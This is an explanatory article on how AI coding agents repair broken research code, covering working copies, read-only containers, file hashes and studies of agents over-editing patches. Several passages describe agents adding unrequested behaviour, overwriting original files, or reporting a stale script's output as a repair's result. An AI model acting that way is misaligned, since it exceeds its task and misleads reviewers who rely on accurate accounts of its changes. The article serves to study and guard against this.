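# Minimal and Traceable Edits to Research Code by AI Agents

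## Why AI agents edit research code

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and acting on the output. Researchers now use such agents to rerun the code behind published studies. Much of that code no longer runs, so the agent has to repair it first, and a repair can change the numbers the code produces. Minimal and traceable editing is a set of practices for keeping such changes from going unnoticed. The agent edits a copy of the script, changes only what the repair needs, preserves what the code computes and records every change. Someone then checks the output before relying on it.

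### Replication packages and reproduction

The code usually comes from a replication package, which contains a study's code, data and instructions. Most authors assemble the package themselves and upload it to a public repository. Packages vary greatly in size. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, downloaded 2,109 packages containing code in R, a free programming language for statistics, from the Harvard Dataverse repository. The median package held 8 files, and only 57% had a file whose name marked it as documentation. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *REPRO-BENCH*, gathered 112 packages, mostly from economics and political science, that averaged 142 files and 4.2 gigabytes. Most of these used Stata, a commercial statistics program, and 15 mixed several languages.

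Reproduction means running the original analysis on the original data to check whether it produces the published results. Replication tests the same question with new data, for instance by surveying a new group of people. A replication package, despite its name, is mainly used for reproduction. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a university news page about a large study, distinguishes both from robustness, which is whether a result holds under a different analysis of the same data.

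The distinction between replication and reproduction matters for judging an agent's work. Many replications give different results from the original study, and the new sample alone can be the cause. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports retests of 274 published claims, 151 of which gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern. A reproduction runs the same code on the same data, so it should give the same number, apart from rounding and analyses that draw random numbers. If it doesn't, either the paper misreported the result or the code, data or software has changed. If an agent edited the code, that edit is one possible cause.

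Human analysts can reproduce most results when they have the data and code. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, drew 600 papers from 62 journals. Where they had both data and code, they reproduced 88.1% of papers at least approximately and 75% precisely, according to the accepted manuscript. For 62.6%, they did little more than run the code, so roughly a quarter of these papers were reproduced only after further work by an analyst. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reproduced more than 85% of the published claims in 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code.

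### Why deposited code fails

The rates are much lower when nobody fixes problems. Trisovic's team ran the R files from their packages, which date from 2010 to 2020, in a clean environment, meaning a fresh installation without the author's own folders and settings. They tried each file under three versions of R. Excluding files that exceeded the time limit, 74% crashed. In *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025) ran 460 R scripts from the Open Science Framework, another repository. Only 119 of them, about 26%, finished without an error, even though the team had scanned each project for the add-on software it used and built an environment with that software installed. The two studies used different repositories and prepared the code differently, so their near-identical rates are weak evidence about whether practice has improved.

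Missing software packages caused 26.1% of the script failures in Saju's study, more than any other problem. R and Python users rely heavily on these packages, which are libraries of ready-made functions that other people maintain, and a script stops if one is absent. Almost all of the projects (98.8%) had no file declaring their dependencies.

Bad file paths came next, at 19.1%. A script that loads data from a folder on its author's computer will fail on any other computer. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) found paths beginning with "C:/Users/" and "D:/Dropbox/" in the packages they gave to agents. They also found scripts that work only inside RStudio, a popular editor for R, and one that stopped because its output folder did not exist.

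Another 18.2% of the failures involved a missing object or function. Sometimes the author forgot to load a package. In other cases the function existed when the author wrote the script but was later removed. Alizadeh's team give the example of a command for adding rows to a table, which was removed in version 2 of pandas, a widely used Python library. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* found the same problem in ecology, where 17 of 141 papers had code that failed because of external packages, mostly after the main R archive dropped a group of packages for maps and spatial data.

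Running scripts in the wrong order can also cause problems. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a package in which one script creates an intermediate dataset and a later script loads it to draw a figure. Running the second script first will probably cause an error, but may instead produce incorrect output. The instructions often omit the intended order, so it has to be inferred from the files each script reads and writes. *PaperRepro* also describes scripts that draw a figure on the screen but never save it. These scripts finish without an error but leave an automated system nothing to compare with the paper, so the agent has to add a line that saves the figure, even though the code works.

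Machine-learning code has its own versions of these faults. *AutoSOTA* (2026), which describes a system for rerunning and improving on published machine-learning work, lists mismatched graphics-card software, missing model files and evaluation scripts that assume a different folder layout.

All such counts understate how much is wrong with a typical script. R stops at the first serious error, so Saju's percentages describe only the first fault in each file, and there may be others further down. Trisovic's team saw this when they wrote a simple program that removed absolute paths, standardised text encoding and installed missing libraries. The program raised the share of files that ran from 25% to 40%, but most of the files had further, more complex errors after the first ones were fixed.

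They also reported that this cleaning never caused a previously working file to crash. To check whether code that ran also gave the published results, they examined a random sample of three packages. In one of them, some decimal digits in the log differed from the original.

### How a coding agent works

Repairing all this by hand is slow. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 650 person-hours on 100 packages for *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) recall that each of their earlier projects, which reanalysed dozens of political science studies, took years, much of it spent deciphering other people's code, repairing paths and rebuilding software environments. Little of this work requires judgement about the research itself, so it is an obvious thing to automate.

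Older tools scanned the code, guessed which software it needed and generated a configuration, all in one pass. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that one such tool cannot go back if its guess is wrong. By contrast, an agent chooses an action, observes the result and adjusts what it does next.

Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, compared this loop with a more limited arrangement. They took five R studies that reproduced fully and created 130 broken test cases by planting errors in copies of the code, ranging from wrong paths and typos to missing blocks of analysis. In the limited arrangement, a language model received the failing script and its error log and returned a new version, which a program then ran, for up to five rounds. In the other, a coding agent worked inside the environment,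 where it could open other files, edit the code and rerun it until the script succeeded or 20 minutes had passed. The agents restored the original output more often (69–96% of the time, against 31–79%). One obvious advantage is that an agent faced with a wrong file path can list the folder to find the file, whereas a model with only the script and the log has to guess.

The edits range from one changed line to a new program. In *DeployBench* (2026), a test of agents on research software, two agents tried to build an old data-storage system whose code relied on functions since removed from a library. The weaker agent corrected some file locations and swapped a few data types, then got stuck and reported partial success. The stronger one wrote a 52-line compatibility file, changed eight other files and got the system working. The researchers' instructions also affect how much an agent changes.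 Alizadeh's team told one agent, Claude Code, to leave the original code alone unless a change was strictly necessary, but told another, Codex, to write a new script for the main analysis, converting Stata code to R where needed and preserving the original analytical logic "whenever possible".

### An example script

A small invented case will serve throughout. A researcher surveyed eight people, four of whom had received some treatment. The treated group answered 4, 6, nothing and 8. The control group answered 3, 5, 4 and 4. The file of answers has the words "no answer" where the third treated person left a blank. This R script compares the groups:

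```r
library(surveyclean)
d <- read.csv("C:/Users/author/Desktop/answers.csv")
d$answer <- clean_answers(d$answer)
m <- tapply(d$answer, d$group, mean, na.rm = TRUE)
cat(m[["treated"]] - m[["control"]])
```

The first line loads a software package (also invented), and the second loads the data. The third line turns the answers into numbers and marks "no answer" as a missing value. The fourth calculates each group's mean, and the setting `na.rm = TRUE` makes R leave out missing values. The last line prints the difference. The treated mean is (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6 and the control mean is (3 + 5 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4, so the script prints 2, the number in the published paper.

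Some years later the script no longer runs. An agent tries it, and R stops at the second line because the folder does not exist on this machine. The agent lists the files in the replication package, finds `answers.csv` next to the script, corrects the path and runs the script again. This time R stops at the third line because the maintainers of `surveyclean` have removed `clean_answers()` from the current version. The agent might install an older version of the package, if one is still available, or write a few lines to do the same job. It then runs the script a third time.

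The agent can correct the path just by finding the right file, but to replace the function it needs to know what the function did, including how it handled "no answer", and the script does not contain that information.

### Three outcomes of a repair

After the repair, the script may still fail, or it may run and print the right result, 2. It may also run and print a wrong result, such as 0.5 if the agent's replacement function counts the missing answer as zero.

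"Right" here means the result that the original code would have given on the original data, even if the original analysis was flawed. Hu's team cite a large reproduction effort in which 25% of the papers had coding errors, not counting trivial ones such as bad paths. They also describe a study whose code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". Its main findings changed considerably when reproducers corrected this. If an agent silently fixed such a mistake while repairing a path, the code would print a different number from the published one, and a reader could not tell whether the paper, the data or the repair caused the difference. The mistake is worth reporting, but as a separate finding.

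The third outcome, a script that runs but gives a wrong result, is the main concern here. A script that still fails wastes time, but nobody will mistake it for a successful reproduction, whereas a wrong number looks just like a right one. The agent's loop makes this worse because it relies on error messages. Once the script runs to the end, there is no error message left to act on, and an agent with no other test will stop. Shah's team therefore counted a repair as successful only if its output matched the original study's stored output.

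It is hard to estimate how often this happens. Muttakin's team, working by hand, got 40 of their 100 packages to run fully, and only 14 of those reproduced the original results. The other 26 include packages that reproduced the results only partly or gave output the team could not verify. Alizadeh's team tested Codex only on results that people had already reproduced by hand, and about one in four of the answers it returned was still wrong. Some of those errors may have nothing to do with edits, since an agent can also misread correct output.

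## Copying a script before editing it

A wrong number is easier to catch if the authors' script still exists as they deposited it. To preserve it, the agent can make a working copy before its first edit, then edit and run only that copy. For example, if the survey script is named `compare.R`, the agent copies it to `compare_modified.R`, corrects the path and replaces `clean_answers()` there, and never writes to `compare.R`.

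### The argument for keeping the original

A reproduction tests a paper's code, so the original script is part of the evidence. If an agent overwrites `compare.R` and the new version prints 2, the agent has only shown that the edited script prints 2. The original may have printed something else, depending on what the agent changed, and nobody can check that without a copy of the original.

The argument also assumes that an agent may make a wrong edit without noticing, as with the replacement function that makes the script print 0.5. Mistakes can build up over a long repair, because an agent that needs several attempts may leave code from an abandoned attempt in the script.

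People need an intact original to deal with a wrong edit. With both versions, a reviewer who gets 0.5 can diff them and start with the two changed lines. The agent can also return to the original if its edits have made things worse. The original matters most for deciding who made an error. Suppose the reviewer notices that the edited script counts missing answers as zero. The edited file alone doesn't show whether the authors or the agent wrote it that way. If the authors did, the published study has a coding error, but if the agent did, the repair failed and the study may be fine.

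A diff of the original and edited scripts compares their text, not their output. The original usually doesn't run, so to compare output, someone has to get it running with as few changes as possible, for instance by correcting only the path and installing the old version of `surveyclean`. If it then prints 2, the agent's replacement function caused the 0.5.

Reviewers need access to an intact version of the original script and need to know that the agent started from it. The agent doesn't strictly have to keep that version on its own machine, since reviewers can usually download the package again from the repository where the authors deposited it. But authors can update their deposits, so a second download may differ from the version the agent edited. Keeping a local copy of the original avoids this problem and takes up almost no space.

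### How PaperRepro edits copies

PaperRepro, which Zhang and colleagues built to assess the reproducibility of social science papers, makes copying part of its procedure. It divides the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools.

A setup agent reads the documentation and code, finds the scripts that produce each table or figure it has to reproduce, and works out the order in which they must run. It writes this order as a plan and creates one script to install all the required software.

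An execution agent then follows the plan. When a script fails, the agent reads the log, edits a copy of the script and tries again. It also adds lines to save any results that a script only displays. Each copy is stored beside the original with "_modified" added to its name, as with `Figure03.R` and `Figure03_modified.R` in the team's case study. The team uses copies so that the package keeps its original state, people can review the changes, and the agent can undo an edit that has side effects. Finally, the agent writes a summary of its changes and output files.

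A scoring agent compares the saved output with the paper and gives a score from 1 to 4. A paper gets a 1 if its main findings do not reproduce, a 2 if there are minor code errors or inconsistencies, a 3 if there are minor differences in presentation, such as rounding, and a 4 if its main findings reproduce fully.

The execution agent edits with a search-and-replace tool, supplying a piece of the existing text and its replacement. For the survey script, these would be `"C:/Users/author/Desktop/answers.csv"` and `"answers.csv"`. The agent does not retype the rest of the script, so it cannot alter another line by accident. This also saves space in the model's context, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once.

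### PaperRepro's results

Zhang and colleagues tested PaperRepro on REPRO-Bench, the set of 112 papers that Hu's team assembled. It gave the correct score for 44.6% of the papers, compared with 36.6% for REPRO-Agent, the best earlier system. Both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so neither figure is a good guide to what current agents can do.

The lead may also be smaller than it looks. The team ran PaperRepro twice on each paper, and one correct answer out of two was enough. They took the figures for the earlier systems from previous papers. If the two runs had succeeded independently, 44.6% would correspond to a single-run score of about 26%. Runs on the same paper probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual single-run score is likely to be higher, but it could still be below 36.6%.

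Another difficulty is that a system can do fairly well on this test without running any code. The team found and corrected problems with 13 of the papers, and PaperRepro reached 50.9% on the corrected benchmark. In that version, 51 of the 112 papers have a true score of 4, so a system that always answered 4 would be right 45.5% of the time.

To see which components mattered, the team removed or merged them one at a time and tested each version on 30 randomly chosen papers. They measured accuracy and what they call executability, which is the share of papers with a true score of 2, 3 or 4 to which the system also gave one of those scores. They assume that a system will give a 1 if it can't run the package or find usable output.

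| Version of PaperRepro | Accuracy | Executability |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3% | 70.8% |
| Without the search-and-replace tool | 36.7% | 41.7% |
| One agent for setup and execution | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| One agent for execution and scoring | 30.0% | 45.8% |
| Without the tool that extracts tables and figures from the paper | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Without the tool for viewing images | 26.7% | 45.8% |

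Without the search-and-replace tool, the execution agent had to rewrite a whole file to change any part of it. Executability then fell by 29 percentage points, more than in any other version. Judging by the percentages, 24 of the 30 papers counted towards this measure, so it fell from 17 papers to 10. Accuracy fell by only two papers, from 13 to 11.

Executability is an imperfect measure of whether the code ran. Removing the image viewer also lowered it by 25 points, even though only the scoring agent uses that tool and the scripts ran as before. The size of the editing tool's benefit is uncertain because the test covered so few papers and the measure is so indirect. The benefit may also depend on the model. In a separate test on 30 papers, executability fell from 72% to 48% when the team gave the execution agent a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes when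 rewriting long files and need the tool less.

None of these comparisons tests copying. The editing-tool result is about the size of edits, since an agent can rewrite a whole file and still save it under a new name. The team did not test a version that edited the originals in place, so the benefit of copying rests on argument alone. Benchmark accuracy would probably be the wrong measure. Copying might raise it slightly by letting the agent undo bad edits, but most of the benefit comes later, when somebody reviews the work. A better experiment would give reviewers a wrong result, with or without the original script, and record how often they correctly traced the error to the original code or the agent's edits.

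### Editing instructions in other systems

Other teams have given their agents quite different instructions. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026) tested agents on replication, where the data are new but the agent often starts from existing code. Its instructions and those of three other set-ups compare with PaperRepro's as follows.

| Set-up | Instruction about existing code | What happens to the original |
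|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Edit a copy, changing as little as possible | Stays beside the copy |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex | Write a new script and revise only that | Stays, but may be hard to compare |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code | Leave the code alone unless a change is strictly necessary, and do not overwrite original files | Stays if the agent thinks of making a copy |
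| Nguyen and colleagues | Make targeted edits to existing files | Changes, and the tool shows a diff |
| Shah and colleagues | Make the smallest necessary fix in the original script | Changes |

Editing a script in place keeps its file name, so other scripts can still find it. Shah's team could safely let their agents do this because they had planted the errors themselves and still had the working scripts. But someone who downloads a real package and tells an agent to edit in place has no spare copy unless they make one.

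The instructions for Claude Code allow the agent to modify original code when necessary, such as when a path is wrong, but a few lines later they forbid it to overwrite original files. The agent can obey both rules by editing a copy, though the instructions don't mention copies.

Codex had a clearer rule. It wrote a new script named `replication_code.R` or `replication_code.py`, and if the script failed, it could revise only that script and the software environment. This protects the original but can make comparison difficult. If the agent reorganises the code, or translates a Stata script into R as the instructions require, a diff will mark nearly every line as changed. A reviewer can still read the two scripts side by side, but no longer has the short list of differences that makes a working copy useful.

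Alizadeh's team first gave Codex the same instructions it had given Claude Code, and Codex answered 47.2% of the questions correctly. With the new instructions, it answered 62.1% correctly. This is the closest these studies come to testing editing instructions, but it can't show that writing a new script helped, because the new instructions also included advice on wrong paths, missing folders and incompatible software. That advice could explain the whole improvement.

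The agent in *ReplicatorBench* has one tool for targeted edits and another for writing whole files. Its instructions are to read a file before changing it and to prefer the targeted tool. In one run, an installation failed because SciPy 1.7.1 did not work with the installed version of Python, so the agent changed the version to 1.7.3 in a configuration file. The tool displayed the old and new lines, and a human supervisor approved the edit before it took effect. The debugging instructions, however, contradict this policy. They tell the agent to fix failing code with the tool for whole files and warn that this will overwrite the file's contents. An agent that followed them literally would replace an entire script to correct one line.

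### Where copying goes wrong

Copying can itself cause errors, especially in packages with several scripts. Suppose the survey package has a second script, `clean.R`, and a master script that runs everything in order:

```r
source("clean.R")
source("compare.R")
```

An agent that has repaired `compare_modified.R` may then follow the authors' instructions and run the master script, which still calls the old `compare.R` and stops with an error at the old path. It is worse if the old script runs without an error, for example because the agent's edit was only meant to correct how the script handled missing answers. The master script then finishes normally, and the agent may report the old script's output as the result of its edit. To avoid this, the agent has to copy the master script too and change the file name there, which adds another edit for reviewers to check.

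Copying a script also doesn't protect the data it writes. The intermediate dataset that Zhang and colleagues describe is named `appendedfinal.dta`. If an agent makes a mistake in a copy of the script that creates this file, and the copy saves its data under the same name, the later script that loads the file will draw the wrong figure. A reviewer who compares that later script with its original will find no difference. If the package included the original `appendedfinal.dta`, the agent has also overwritten the record of what the original code produced.

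Repeated attempts cause a third problem. After an hour's work, a folder may contain `compare_modified.R`, `compare_modified2.R` and `compare_fixed.R`. One may have the right path, another may handle missing answers correctly, and any of them could have produced the reported result. The agent should keep one working copy of each original and record which file produced each result.

Copying the whole package to a new folder usually solves the problems with master scripts and intermediate data. Every file keeps its name, so scripts that refer to each other by relative paths use the edited versions, and new data files do not overwrite the originals. Absolute paths still need to be checked, because they can point to the original files. The main drawback is the storage required, which is manageable for one study but adds up over hundreds.

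### Copies and version control

Programmers may object that version control makes copying the script unnecessary. Git, the most widely used version-control program, stores snapshots of a folder, called commits. If someone commits the untouched package before the agent starts, the agent can edit `compare.R` in place. One command then lists every changed line, and another restores the original. The master script keeps working, and the folder doesn't fill with copies. If the agent commits after each edit, reviewers can also follow the repair step by step, whereas a "_modified" file contains only the end result.

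The objection is largely right. A commit of the untouched package keeps the original intact, so preservation doesn't require a separate file. But that commit has to come before any edits. A package downloaded from a repository such as Dataverse usually arrives as an ordinary folder with no Git history. If the agent edits a script before anyone makes a commit, Git will record the edited version as the starting point.

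Git also handles very large files poorly, and users often tell it to ignore them, in which case it can't restore an overwritten dataset. Its history normally sits in a hidden folder alongside the files, where an agent that can run any command can rewrite or delete it. So it makes sense to use both methods, with Git tracking edits in a working copy of the package and the untouched package stored somewhere else.

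### Requests and enforced rules

Most of the safeguards described so far are instructions, which make an agent less likely to overwrite a script but don't prevent it from doing so. Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code not to overwrite original files, yet their permission file allowed every edit, every write and almost every shell command without approval. The same file blocked web access and edits to two of the user's personal configuration files, so the team could have added a similar rule for the originals. That rule would also have to cover shell commands, because an agent can overwrite a script from the shell without using its editing tool.

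The same distinction applies to PaperRepro, whose safeguards are instructions in the prompt and the option of running it in a container. *ReplicatorBench* goes a little further, with a tool for writing whole files that won't replace an existing file unless the agent sets an option to allow it. This prevents accidental overwrites but doesn't stop an agent that chooses to overwrite a file. The approval step can, because the edit waits for a person, but it is optional and would be slow for a repair with dozens of edits.

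Shah's team faced a similar problem with the correct output. They stored it where the agents could read it and told the agents not to look at it until the repaired script had run. They read the logs and found that every agent had complied. They acknowledge that nothing in the set-up enforced this, and recommend keeping the correct output in a separate environment.

A read-only mount enforces the rule for original scripts. It relies on a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and software. Whoever starts the container decides which folders from the host computer to make available, or mount, inside it, and can mark any of them as read-only. With Docker, a common container program, the command might look like this:

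```
docker run \
  -v /studies/survey:/original:ro \
  -v /studies/survey-copy:/workspace \
  r-environment
```

The first folder holds the deposited package, and `ro` makes it read-only. The second holds a full copy in which the agent can work. If the agent tries to change anything in `/original`, the system blocks the change and returns an error, whether it came from an editing tool, a shell command or one of the package's own scripts. The agent needs the writable copy because many research scripts save output in their own folder and would fail if they could not.

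A container without the read-only setting does not give this protection. It keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer, but changes to an ordinary mounted folder also change the files on the host. Shah and colleagues started a fresh container for every test case, which stopped software installed in one test from affecting the next, but the scripts were in an ordinary working directory where the agents could edit everything. Ordinary file permissions are weaker still, because an agent running under the owner's account can usually turn write access back on.

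File hashes let a researcher check afterwards that the originals are intact. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file's contents into a string of 64 characters, which is always the same for the same contents. Changing one character of `compare.R` would almost certainly produce a different string. The researcher can hash every file in the package before the agent starts, store the list where the agent can't write to it, and hash the files again at the end. This taklittle time and covers data as well as code, so it would also reveal an overwritten `appendedfinal.dta`. A hash can't prevent a change, show which line is different or restore the old version, so the researcher still needs an untouched copy.

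## When an edit is minimal

An intact original lets a reviewer see what the agent changed, and the changes are easier to read if the agent made only the ones the repair needed. Researchers have measured this in three ways: counting the changed lines, comparing the edit with the smallest fix known to work, and testing whether the repair still passes its check when each piece of the edit is removed. An edit is minimal in this last sense if removing any part of it makes the repair fail its check.

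### Three measures

Suppose the agent repairs the survey script by correcting the path and replacing `clean_answers(d$answer)` with `as.numeric(d$answer)`, which turns numeric answers into numbers and any other text, such as "no answer", into a missing value. It also renames `m` to `group_means` in the last two lines. The agent has changed four lines when only two needed to change, and the script would still print 2 without the renaming. The edit is larger than necessary by all three measures.

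The measures give different results if the agent writes a 12-line function instead of using `as.numeric()`. The function increases both the line count and the distance from the smallest fix. But the script stops at the third line without it, so the function as a whole is necessary. A roundabout repair can pass a necessity test as long as the repair needs every part of it to work.

Counting lines is easy, but it doesn't distinguish padding from a repair that needs many lines. Comparing an edit with the smallest fix is more informative, but someone has to know that fix, usually because they planted the fault, and a different but equally good fix will look excessive. Testing whether each changed line is necessary requires only a check that the repair works, so researchers can do it on real repairs, but the result depends on the quality of the check. If the check is that the survey script runs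 to the end, any line that affects only the printed number will seem unnecessary.

### Delta debugging

The necessity test comes from delta debugging, a method for finding which part of an input makes a program crash. The main example in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) is an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser. Zeller and Hildebrandt's program removed pieces of the page, checked whether the browser still crashed, and ended up with the one line responsible.

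Zeller's draft of *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* defines several kinds of minimum. The global minimum is the smallest set of pieces of the input that still causes the crash. Finding it by testing alone would require trying every combination, which means over a million tests for 20 pieces. A local minimum is a crashing set that contains no smaller crashing set, and confirming one takes nearly as many tests. Zeller therefore settles for a weaker property, 1-minimality, which means that removing any single piece makes the crash disappear. Confirming this takes one test per piece.

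For a repair, the pieces are the changes to the code, and the outcome to preserve is that the script passes its check. An edit can have the weaker property and still include unnecessary changes. In the survey script, restoring the old name `m` in only one of the last two lines makes the script fail because the names no longer match, but restoring it in both works. A test that undoes one line at a time would therefore classify both changes as necessary, although the script passes without them.

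Zeller's algorithm saves time by starting with large pieces. It splits the input in half and tests each half. If one half still causes the crash, the algorithm discards the other and repeats the process. If neither does, it divides the input more finely and tests each piece, then the input without that piece. In an example with eight changes, three of which have to occur together, this takes 19 different tests. In the worst case, the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of pieces. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, another paper on the method, reports that grouping code changes by file or function saves a lot of testing. This would matter for research code, where each test means rerunning the analysis. If each run takes an hour, 19 tests take most of a day.

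### Testing agents' patches block by block

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, applied the one-piece-at-a-time test to 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI agent across 18 models. Most of the runs (6,728) came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects, each with the developers' own fix and tests for judging new ones. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

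The team split each patch, the set of changes an agent submitted, into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They put one block back to its original text, reran the benchmark's tests, and repeated this for every block. A block is needed if the tests fail without it. The share of needed blocks is the patch's necessity precision, or NP:

```
n(u) = 1 - O(S without u)
NP   = [n(u1) + n(u2) + ... + n(uN)] / N
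```

Here S is the final code, u is one of the patch's N blocks, and O is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

The team's example is a function that should return an empty value for an empty date but stops with an error instead. An agent submits four blocks: a check on the input's type, the fix, a renamed variable and a debugging message. The test fails if the fix is removed, so O is 0 and n is 1 for that block. The test still passes if any one of the other blocks is removed, so n is 0 for each of them. NP is therefore (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.25.

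On SWE-bench Verified, most of the agents' extra edits were outside the program's own code. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, which looks like severe over-editing if size is the only measure. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, documentation 13%, comments and formatting 5%, and code 21%. In code alone, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developers (0.86 times as many). On DeepSWE, where tasks mostly ask for new features and the patches are much larger, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

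On average, 11% of the code blocks in a SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. This average gives every patch equal weight, and a patch with only one code block counts as having no unneeded blocks by definition. Pooling the blocks from all patches gives about 26% (3,987 of some 15,190). The same calculation gives 33% for the developers' patches.

The team's definition of a block also hides some unnecessary changes. The four edited lines of the survey script are adjacent, so they would form one block and score 1, even though they include needless renaming. A new file also counts as one block, so the script that Alizadeh's team had Codex write from scratch would probably score 1 too, however much it departed from the original.

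A language model wrote short programs, called probes, that ran the changed code with and without a given unneeded block and compared the results. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks that could be probed, 89% changed the code's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on similar inputs. A reviewer therefore can't skip a block just because the tests pass without it.

Very little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring the problem, reproducing it or trying out an idea, while 83% came from steps in which it was writing the fix. Removing stray print statements and abandoned experiments would therefore make little difference. A language model classified the steps, and no person checked its labels. A second model agreed with it on whether a step was debugging for 89% of the steps in a large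 sample.

The choice of model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left an average of 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 1.23 for Gemini.

### Why the comparison with developers reverses

When judged by the benchmark's tests, agents did slightly better than developers, with an average NP for code of 0.887 against 0.864. Under a stricter check, developers did better, at 0.970 against 0.925.

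The stricter check adds the probes and runs them on the developers' version of the program too. Suppose the tests pass without a block, but removing it changes how the program behaves on the probes. The block counts as needed if the developers' version behaves like the agent's full patch, since the developers evidently wanted that behaviour too, and remains unneeded if their version behaves like the patch without the block. The stricter check reclassified 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks as needed, but only 35% of the agents'.

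Part of that gap comes from the check itself, because a developer's block that changes behaviour is part of the developers' version and so always matches it, while an agent's block has to match choices the agent never saw. Counting every block that changes behaviour as needed instead put agents ahead again, by 0.8 percentage points.

The reversal is therefore weak evidence that agents write more useless code than developers, but better evidence that they add behaviour nobody asked for. About 45% of the agents' probed blocks changed what the program did in a way that the developers' fix did not. Some of those changes may be improvements in general software, but even those are a problem in a reproduction.

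### Over-editing by size, and instructions to prevent it

Two earlier studies reported widespread over-editing, judging by patch size. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' fixes on SWE-bench Verified. Every system changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 122% more, or about 2.2 times as many. Goel and colleagues reported a similar figure, and their breakdown suggests that much of the excess was tests. Luo's data partly support this, since the four systems with the largest patches were also the four that most often left edits to tests or reproduction scripts in them.

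In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) compared models' edits with a known smallest fix. They planted one or two small errors in each of 400 short Python functions, which could always be undone by changing at most two lines. They counted the tokens (names, operators and other basic units of code) that a model changed, as a share of the function's length. They then subtracted the share that the smallest fix would change, so a result of zero means that the model changed no more than it had to.

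One function needed a one-line correction. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including code to convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. Its version passed all the tests, but in a statistical script, any of those additions could alter an estimate. Of the 530 passing repairs that differed most from the smallest fix, a language model classified 35% as changing the function's outputs, its side effects or the data passed to it. Other models agreed only moderately with these classifications, so the percentage is rough. A person also examined 100 passing repairs that changed much more code than the smallest fix, and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

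Both studies looked at whether asking for small edits helps, and they reached opposite conclusions. Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points to about 84%. The excess fell in all 50 model configurations they tried. Stronger wording had a larger effect on the one model they tested it with, Qwen3-14B. Its excess was 0.123 with no such instruction, 0.074 with the original instruction, 0.035 when they asked for the smallest possible patch and 0.024 when they set a limit of three lines. It repaired about 80% of the functions in each case.

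Luo and colleagues found that systems explicitly told to keep patches small produced patches 209% larger than the developers', compared with 191% for systems not told this. But the systems also differed in their models and design, and some builders may have added the instruction because their system was already over-editing. Zhu's team changed only the instruction, so their result is much better evidence that asking for small edits works.

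It is less clear that asking for a minimal edit works for a long repair. Zhu's functions averaged ten lines, and the model returned each one in a single reply, whereas an agent may edit a research script dozens of times. Luo's team found that systems that revise their patches repeatedly produced patches 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% larger for other systems. This is also only an association, but it gives reason to doubt that one sentence at the start will keep a long repair small. Still, the instruction takes almost no effort to add, and PaperRepro and Shah's team already use a version of it.

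### Removing unneeded edits afterwards

The benchmark's tests are not available in ordinary use, so Goel's team tried to remove unneeded code without them. One method, pruning, undoes each block in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. The other, self-audit, gives a model the problem and the finished diff and requires it to justify every block and drop any it can't. The auditor was usually the model that had written the patch. The team scored both methods with the stricter check.

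| Method | Share of unneeded blocks removed (recall) | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded (precision) | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning by tests | 67% | 46% | 89% |
| Self-audit | 36% | 66% | 98% |

Pruning finds almost twice as much unneeded code, but more than half of what it removes was needed. Most of these mistakes involved behaviour that no available test covered. Pruning also worked on only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, mainly because the rest had no separate test command to rerun. The team ran the audit on a larger set of patches, so the two rows are not strictly comparable. Removing only the blocks that both methods flagged gave 68% precision but found just 27% of the unneeded code, hardly an improvement on the audit alone.

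Stopping the agent earlier did not help either. The team graded the patch from the first point at which all the agent's own tests passed, and most of the unneeded code was already there.

Luo's team trained a separate model, RECAP, to rewrite finished patches more concisely. Across four repair systems, it cut the average patch from 242% larger than the developers' to 4% larger, and the number of solved tasks rose for three systems and fell slightly for the fourth. For one system, RECAP fixed 31 incorrect patches but broke 27 correct ones. A researcher with a single replication package would not benefit from that net gain if RECAP broke their patch.

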